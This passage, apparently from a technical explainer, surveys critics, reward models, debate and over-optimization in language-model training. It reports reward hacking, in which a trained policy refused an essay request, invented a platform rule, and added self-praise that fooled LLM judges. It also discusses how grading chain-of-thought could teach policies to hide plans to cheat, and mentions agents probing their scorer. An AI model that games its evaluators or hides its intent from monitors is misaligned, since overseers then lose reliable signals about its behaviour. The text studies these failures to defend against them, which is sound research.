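The gains on code were smaller. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, RLAC averaged 56.6% across several benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for training on the dataset's own tests, 55.3% for a reward model and 55.1% for no further training. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, while the method using the dataset's tests ran 7.86 million. But RLAC also trained on only 2,000 problems, compared with about 22,000 for the other method, so it ran roughly 96 tests per problem against 357. The critic's advantage on code is that it can write tests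 that aren't in the dataset. Such tests take little compute, and Wu and colleagues don't regard running fewer of them as the main benefit.

### What happens when the critic stops learning

To see whether the critic needs to keep learning, the researchers froze it and trained only the policy. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B, the FactScore was slightly higher with the frozen critic (0.825) than with the learning critic (0.817). But the biographies contained an average of only 17.8 correct facts with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic and 19.6 for the untrained model. FactScore doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography with fewer claims can still score well. In this test, the learning critic was therefore preferable only for readers who want information as well as accuracy.

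The frozen critic also became less useful as training went on. Eventually, about 81% of the statements it picked out were true, compared with about 60% for the learning critic. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. Some decline is expected when a policy makes fewer mistakes, but the learning critic kept finding errors even though its policy ended up better. That policy solved only two more of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, scoring 93.3% compared with 92.1%.

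The validator mattered more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts on the biographies with random ones, the FactScore fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619.

### A reward from expert answers

No validator can settle whether a poem is good, but there are many good poems to learn from. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used such examples to train a critic, in a method they called RARO. The critic reads a question and two answers, one by an expert and one by the policy. It has to pick out the expert's answer or declare a tie. For mathematics, the rewards were:

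| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is the expert's | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is the expert's | 0 | 1 |

A critic that guesses earns 0.5 on average. Declaring a tie therefore pays whenever the critic's chance of being right is below 55%.

The method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from good behavior to a reward that would produce it. Suppose a reward $r_\phi$ has adjustable parameters $\phi$. The aim is to choose $\phi$ so that the best policy under a KL penalty gives the expert's answers a high probability. By the reweighting formula, the logarithm of that probability is $r_\phi(x,y)/\beta - \log Z$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $\phi$. The gradient of $\log Z$ is the average gradient of $r_\phi/\beta$ over the policy's own answers, so the direction in which to change $\phi$ is

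$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\right]\right)$$

Each update raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's answers. Once the two kinds of answer have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the reward stops changing. This derivation applies to a critic that scores one answer at a time, but Cai and colleagues switched to comparing pairs because it worked better in practice.

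Supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers would be simpler, but it wouldn't teach a model to reason its way to them, because the examples contain only the answers and many lines of reasoning could lead to each one. In RARO, the policy writes its own reasoning and the critic judges only the answer.

On Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 54.4% of problems after training with RARO. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers reached 40.7%, and reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers reached 57.7%. RARO trailed the checking program by more on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with RARO, 66.2% with the program, and 49.3% with the best alternative that didn't use one.

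For poetry, the experts were published poets. GPT-5 chose the trained 7-billion-parameter model's poem over the original 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics results because GPT-5 had also written the prompts from the original poems, and no human readers compared the poems.

RARO trains a policy to produce outputs that the critic can't distinguish from the expert's, which can differ from writing well. If the policy wrote a better poem than the expert but in a recognizably different style, the critic would get its full reward for telling the two poems apart and the policy would get none. RLAC avoids this problem because its critic has to name a specific fault that the validator can confirm.

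### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

RARO closely resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 and used mostly for images. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, as RARO's policy learns to fool its critic.

A GAN's images consist of continuous numbers, so the training program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the discriminator's verdict. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't change by a small amount, so RARO's policy receives only a reward for the whole answer and learns from it by GRPO. The policy also starts as a capable language model, while a GAN's generator usually starts from random parameters. A typical discriminator classifies one image at a time, while RARO's critic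 writes out its reasoning before comparing two answers.

GANs are known for unstable training. A discriminator can forget how to recognize an old trick once the generator stops using it, and the generator can then return to that trick. Cai and colleagues saw the same cycle in RARO and added several safeguards. They removed these one at a time when training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

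| Version | What happened in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Steady improvement | 41.3% |
| Critic doesn't write out its reasoning | It always declared a tie | 35.9% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | The policy's reward varied widely | 36.9% |
| No ties allowed | The final policy was less accurate | 38.6% |
| No store of earlier answers | Rewards swung up and down, then the critic always declared a tie | 35.4% |
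| Separate models for policy and critic | The final policy was less accurate | 39.4% |

Half of the critic's training examples come from the store of earlier answers, so the critic keeps training on tricks that the policy has abandoned. Using one model for both roles saves memory, but its accuracy benefit could be due to chance, because each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Each RARO training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath than a step with a checking program, and RARO also needed more steps.

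The safeguards did not fully stabilize training on poetry. The rewards of both the policy and the critic rose and fell repeatedly. The policy's scores on held-out prompts also rose and fell, but improved overall.

### Critiques that lead to better answers

An adversarial critic only has to expose a fault, but repairing the output also requires knowing what to change. Researchers have trained models to write critiques for this purpose.

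In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and compared critiques of the code. A reward model trained on their comparisons supplied the reward for PPO. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, though contractors working with them reported fewer than the models did alone. Because CriticGPT's reward came from human approval, it could in principle earn a high reward for a convincing description of an imaginary bug.

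CTRL, which Xie, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards a critique if it leads to a revised program that passes its tests. A second model, which stays frozen, reads the critique and revises its own program in response.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CRITIQUE-RL*, found that rewards based only on the revised answer don't reliably teach a model to tell right answers from wrong ones. They used school-level mathematics problems and a frozen model that answers, reads a critique and answers again. They tried three rewards:

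- The first was 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 otherwise.
- The second subtracted the score of the original answer from the score of the revised one.
- The third was 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the final answer was wrong.

With the first two rewards, the critiques became too cautious and left many wrong answers uncorrected. This similarity is expected, because the score of the original answer is already settled when the model writes its critique, so subtracting it only changes the baseline. With the third reward, the critiques corrected more mistakes but also led the answering model to abandon too many right answers. Each reward made the model better at recognizing either right or wrong answers and worse at recognizing the other kind.

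An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the answering model is right 70% of the time at first. An objection leads it to fix 30% of its wrong answers and spoil 20% of its right ones, and approval changes nothing. The average rewards are then:

| Critiques | Reward for a right final answer | Reward that favors corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Always object | 0.65 | 0.20 |
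| Object only to wrong answers | 0.79 | 0.23 |

Although perfect judgment would maximize both rewards, a model that can't yet judge well can raise the first by approving more often, or the second by objecting more often, without judging any better. The feedback on its judgment is also unreliable. A correct objection brings no reward if the answering model fails to fix the mistake, and a mistaken one brings no penalty if that model keeps its right answer.

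Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the verdict, giving 1 for correctly marking the original answer as right or wrong and 0 otherwise. The second rewards a right final answer, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the one produced by the first stage. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Xi and colleagues trained the CTRL version themselves, applying CTRL's reward to mathematics instead of code.

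| Training for critiques | MATH, final answers right | MATH, verdicts right | GSM8K, final answers right | GSM8K, verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems, Critique-RL beat CTRL by only 0.8 points. Critique-RL's critiques also contained better advice. When an outside check told the answering model which of its MATH answers were wrong, so that the critics' verdicts no longer mattered, 63.1% of the final answers were correct with Critique-RL and 57.6% with CTRL.

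Rewarding the verdict seems to have mattered more than the order of the stages. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time with both stages and 79.7% with the second stage alone, compared with 69.3% for CTRL. The direct reward requires known answers only during training.

### Debate

In RLAC, a validator decides whether the critic's objection is correct, and the policy cannot reply. Many questions have no validator, and a person may not be able to tell whether an objection is sound. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a more general form, in which two models defend different answers and take turns criticizing each other's arguments. A judge, usually imagined as a person, decides which model won. The models receive opposite rewards, so each is trained both to argue for its own answer and to find faults in the other's.

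The central claim is that the honest model wins because refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one number. Each model states a subtotal for each half of the list. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they split that half again. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The dishonest model has to defend a false subtotal in every round, and the honest model only has to point it out.

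Irving, Christiano and Amodei made the claim precise with complexity theory. A judge who can do only limited checking can verify a short proof from one model, which covers the class of problems called NP. With two models that play perfectly, the same judge can reach correct answers on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly a very long time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

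The main objection concerns perfect play. In the example, the honest model can always find a half that the other got wrong. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described arguments in which it can't find the mistake. A dishonest model constructs a long argument containing a mistake that neither model can locate. The honest model may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but it can only reply that one of the steps must be wrong. The judge can't accept that reply as a general rule, because a dishonest model could say the same about any long, correct argument.

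Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offered a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version of debate, one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest model can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on very small errors in those estimates. It is unknown how many real questions meet this condition.

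Experiments have favored debate most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one; language-model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had a limited way to check the debaters' claims.

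*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), covered a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model assigned at random to defend a right or a wrong answer. They were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and other tasks without hidden information, debate had mixed results compared with the judge answering alone.

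Most of these debaters were prompted, not trained to debate, so their results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning would do. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested the effect of training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, again with questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges became more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent to point out its errors, did not improve accuracy.

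## When the policy learns to exploit its critic

Just as a debater trained to persuade a judge can win without being right, a policy trained on a critic's score can raise the score without doing what the developers wanted it to measure. This is called reward hacking. Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs falls. In both cases the critic's scores are no longer valid for the outputs that training moves the policy toward, which violates the fifth premise of the argument that a critic lets a model surpass its examples.

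### How training finds a critic's errors

The update rule receives only the critic's score. If one output scores 3 because it is excellent and another scores 3 because the critic misread it, training makes both more probable by the same amount. Training for high scores therefore finds the critic's errors as readily as it finds good outputs, and if exploiting an error scores higher than doing the task well, the policy will eventually do that instead.

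The reweighting formula for the ideal policy shows how a policy comes to exploit its critic. Suppose a starting model writes an ordinary answer 69.9% of the time, a good answer 30% of the time and a text that fools the critic 0.1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the critic scores them 0, 1 and 3.

| KL coefficient β | Outputs that fool the critic | Average score | Average true value |
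|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 70.7% | 2.39 | −0.44 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, because good answers also become more common. At β = 0.3, the formerly rare trick dominates, and a developer who watched only the average score would think training was going better than ever. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

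### Three sources of error

A critic can be biased toward a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy can then get a higher reward by padding its answers.

A critic can also be unreliable on unfamiliar outputs. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, but that pattern may not hold at lengths the data never included. Ziegler's sentiment classifier failed this way when it gave high scores to strings of repeated words.

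The third source of error exists only when the critic reads the output as language, so it doesn't affect a program that compares two numbers. The output can contain text about how it should be graded, and the critic may grade it accordingly.

Ordinary random error is less dangerous than any of these. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues show that the average true quality of outputs with a score of $s$ is

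$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, outputs that score 4 have an average quality of 2. A higher score still means higher average quality, so this kind of error cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to reward models failing on unfamiliar outputs.

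### The curve from 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure true quality throughout training, but this would have taken far too many human judgments. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

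The learned score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each experiment. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β already stands for the KL coefficient here.) The score is set to zero at the start of training.

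With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, a divergence of 4 gives $d = 2$ and a gold score of $2(1 - 0.4 \times 0.69) \approx 1.45$. The score peaks at 1.79 when $d = e^{a/b - 1} \approx 4.5$, a divergence of about 20. It falls to 1.35 at a divergence of 64, and at about 148 the policy is no better than when it started.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$. In the invented example, lowering $b$ to 0.3 would raise the peak gold score to 3.1 and move it to a divergence of about 106. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

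The researchers also studied best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher learned score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and with 30,000 candidates the chosen answer again had a high gold score.

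Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length, an obvious bias, did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

How far a developer can safely train depends on how much preference data the critic learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyzed a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

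$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles that logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons well, but those experiments selected or reweighted outputs and did not use PPO or GRPO.

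### Judges that reason before scoring

Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formula might break down once policies could. Liu, Yu and colleagues, who are not the group behind Self-RedTeam, found such a case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study of general instruction following, where no program can check the answers.

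The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models as judges on those scores. One group of judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. Another group, with 1.7 to 8 billion, also learned to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning, and was then trained with GRPO to match its scores. The judges supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. After up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, the evaluator scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The evaluator was not directly involved in training the policies, but it was not fully independent because the judges had learned from its labels.

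The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the evaluator on a fixed test set (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when the judge was used to train a policy.

| Judge | Agreement | Evaluator's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, score only, with the evaluator's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
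| 4B, imitating the evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitating the evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement score on a fixed test poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but still led to reward hacking, while the 4-billion-parameter judge with the lowest agreement seemed to resist it. Among the judges that only output a score, larger ones delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Judges that wrote longer reasoning did better than those that wrote little. The policies also eventually learned to exploit the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

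With the larger reasoning judges, the evaluator's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then, oddly, shot up. Researchers read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused. It claimed that a platform rule forbade such essays, made up the text of that rule, and added a note, written as if the answer had already ended, that praised the refusal as correct. The evaluator treated the invented rule as real and gave the answer a 9.

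The judges' instructions already included a warning about answers written to get a high score. The researchers rewrote the evaluator's instructions to target this particular trick, but the trick still worked.

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy won 89.6% of the time, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On difficult technical requests it won only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on technical requests. It invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The policies based on Qwen models did much worse on this benchmark.

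The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which revealed the problem, but here it rose because the policy had found an error that the judge and the evaluator shared. The judges had learned to reproduce the evaluator's reasoning, so it is not surprising that they miss some of the same errors. The result also weakens any other evidence for critics that depends on a language model's verdicts, such as Arena-Hard win rates, unless someone has read the answers.

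### A stronger KL penalty

Keeping the policy closer to its starting model works in the invented example above, but the experimental results are less encouraging. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty just stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although they cautioned that other training settings might give a different result. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter judge, and reward hacking appeared with all of them.

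A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage from unfamiliar outputs, but it does less about a bias that already affects ordinary text. The developer also has to know where quality peaks, which requires some measure of quality other than the critic.

### Several critics

Averaging the scores of several critics reduces errors that are independent between critics. If one critic's random errors have the same variance as true quality, then on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean reflects true quality. With four such critics, the error variance falls to a quarter, and that share rises to 80%. A more cautious method uses the lowest score, so an output has to satisfy every critic.

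Aouad and colleagues list combining critics and using deliberately pessimistic scores among the methods that can reduce over-optimization. But averaging critics' scores doesn't remove an error that all the critics share, and language models often share errors. The trick in Liu and colleagues' study fooled a small Qwen judge, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which come from two companies, so a panel of those three would have approved it unanimously. Critics of different kinds, such as a language model judge and a program that counts words, are more likely to make different mistakes.

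### Retraining the critic on new outputs

A critic that has become unreliable on the policy's latest outputs can learn from fresh labels for them. Gao and colleagues estimated what this might achieve. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula becomes

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With the invented constants from before and $d = 8$, one reward model gives a gold score of 1.35, and four used in succession give 5.8. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good on the new outputs as the first was on the old ones, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

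An experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) suggests that this is too optimistic when the updates are small. It used tasks where an expert can judge the work but has time for only a few examples. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In each case, the critic was another copy of the policy's starting model. The researchers stopped training when the expert's scores began to fall, had the expert write feedback on new outputs, and used it to correct the critic.

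They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. That training took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments and raised scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for experiment plans.

| How the expert corrected the critic | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, stopping at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
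| Fine-tuning on the expert's feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For stories, the gain was about 14 points, or 35% of the available improvement, using some 3,000 expert judgments. Nearly all of it came before or just after the first rewrite of the critic's instructions. For experiment plans, new instructions did no better than leaving the critic unchanged and stopping training in time. Fine-tuning worked much better in both cases.

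The expert's written comments mattered more than its scores. When a story critic was trained on the scores alone, with as much data as the most successful version, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their judges needed the evaluator's reasoning. In both studies, the model that gave this feedback also judged how well the policy had done, so a trick that fooled it would have counted as progress. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their experts were language models, whose opinions are probably more uniform than people's.

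In RLAC, too, the frozen critic found fewer real faults as the policy changed. Retraining the critic is the best-supported remedy when it has fallen behind the policy, but this depends on someone noticing in time, because Ye and Benton found that an over-optimized policy was difficult to bring back.

### Repairing the reward model first

Red teaming usually looks for failures in the target without checking the reward model. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for requests on which both fail. If the target gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly, further training on that reward will make the reply more common.

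Their red-team agent is an 8-billion-parameter model that composes requests from a catalogue of components, such as a harmful topic and a task. For every request it also writes one harmful reply and one safe reply. The target, Qwen3-1.7B, answers the request, and a judge rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). Separately, the reward model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Skywork, scores the agent's two replies. This sorts the failures into three groups:

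| Target's answer | Reward model | Liang and colleagues use the case to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Rewards the agent's harmful reply | The reward model |
| Harmful | Gives harm a low score | The target |
| Harmful | Gives harm a high score | Both |

The agent's parameters don't change. Instead, the program makes a component more likely to appear again after it contributes to a failure. It multiplies the component's weight by

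$$1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\, 1\right)$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's rating and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. A fully harmful answer with a reward of 20 raises the weight by 30%. A cap stops any single component from dominating, and related components also become more likely.

The researchers first fine-tune the reward model to prefer safe replies in the cases where it failed, mixing in general data on helpfulness and on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They then train the target by reinforcement learning, with the repaired reward model as its critic. If they trained the target first, it would learn from the same reward model that had given its harmful answers high scores.

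The first two columns of results give the share of answers that the judge rated completely safe on two collections of harmful requests. The third gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the target refused. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Safety data | Repaired | StrongReject | HarmBench | Refused harmless | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% | 75% | 7% | 48% |
| General dataset, 10,800 pairs | Both | 94% | 88% | 9% | 61% |
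| ARES | Target only | 94% | 86% | 9% | 58% |
| ARES | Both | 97% | 95% | 10% | 56% |

The last two rows come closest to testing the effect of repairing the reward model, and the difference on HarmBench is large. But the version that repaired only the target used 3,000 successful requests, while the full version used 4,000 samples, so the comparison is not exact. The main comparisons also don't include the two repairs in reverse order, so the support for repairing the reward model first comes mostly from argument rather than experiment.

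When Liang and colleagues repeated the search on the repaired system, the share of requests that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The second search used the same kind of requests as the first, so the drop is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. They covered only single requests in text, and they acknowledge that the judge's blind spots limit what the method can find. The same judge also scored the safety tests, though they checked it on 100 examples against three security researchers, who agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones.

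When trained without the data on harmless requests, the repaired target was even safer on StrongReject, at 99%, but it refused 19% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

### Validators and spot checks

A validator like RLAC's gives no credit for persuasive wording, and even a crude one can help. A word count would have shown that the refusal in Liu and colleagues' example was not a 350-word essay. But a validator protects only the property it checks. An agent with access to tools may also investigate the scoring system. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July incident seemed mainly motivated by learning how their scorer worked.

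Like Liu and colleagues, people who read a sample of the outputs can notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. How many outputs they need to read depends on how common the trick is. If it appears in every output, one is enough. If it appears in 1% of them, reading 100 random outputs gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and reading 300 gives a 95% chance. Spot checks therefore catch widespread tricks well but often miss ones that are just beginning to spread.

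A small sample can also show whether more training is likely to help. Ye and Benton point out that, to a first approximation, one update changes the expert's average score in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{critic}}\right]$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for an output and $A_{\text{critic}}$ is the advantage calculated from the critic's scores. Suppose the critic gives four stories advantages of +2, 0, −1 and −1, and the expert scores them 60, 50, 40 and 50. The average product is $(120 + 0 - 40 - 50)/4 = 7.5$, so the update should help. If the critic's favorite story is really worth only 30, the average is −7.5, and the same update makes the policy worse. In practice the estimate was noisy. Measuring the agreement between critic and expert cleanly took around a thousand judgments, and positive agreement did not always lead to improvement.

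Human checkers can also reward the appearance of success. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. In such a case, checking the output with tools or from another angle would help more than asking additional people the same question.

### What a critic should see

A critic needs enough information to check the work, such as a reference answer or test results. Showing it the policy's evaluation of its own work is riskier. In Liu and colleagues' study, self-praise inside an answer helped raise the answer's score. DeepSeekMath-V2 countered this risk by rewarding accurate self-assessment.

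The hardest case is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Graders that saw it could catch some cheating, since a policy that intends to cheat sometimes writes down its plan. But penalizing the policy for writing the plan could teach it to leave the plan out and cheat anyway.

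Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns an average reward of 0.6 and cheating earns 1. A grader that reads the reasoning subtracts 0.8 whenever it finds a plan to cheat. Cheating with a written plan now earns 0.2, so the policy will abandon it, but cheating without writing down the plan still earns 1. Training then favors cheating without a written plan over honest work, and the developers lose the clearest sign that anything is wrong. If the grader never sees the reasoning, cheating earns 1 whether or not the policy writes down its plan, so the reward creates no direct incentive to hide it.

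A separate monitor can then read the reasoning and alert people, provided that its verdicts don't become part of the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning may contain information, such as an intent to misbehave, that training penalizes in the outputs. The developers still have to fix the task or the critic that rewarded cheating. If they instead trained the policy until the monitor stopped raising alarms, the policy would again be under pressure to hide its intent.

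A grader that sees only the answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and a process reward model can't score steps hidden from it. Training on the answer alone may still change how the model reasons, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behavior, and reports that reinforcement learning at the current scale does not appear to reduce it much.

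OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. However, accidentally scoring chains of thought in part of the training is a milder test than deliberately penalizing suspicious reasoning throughout.
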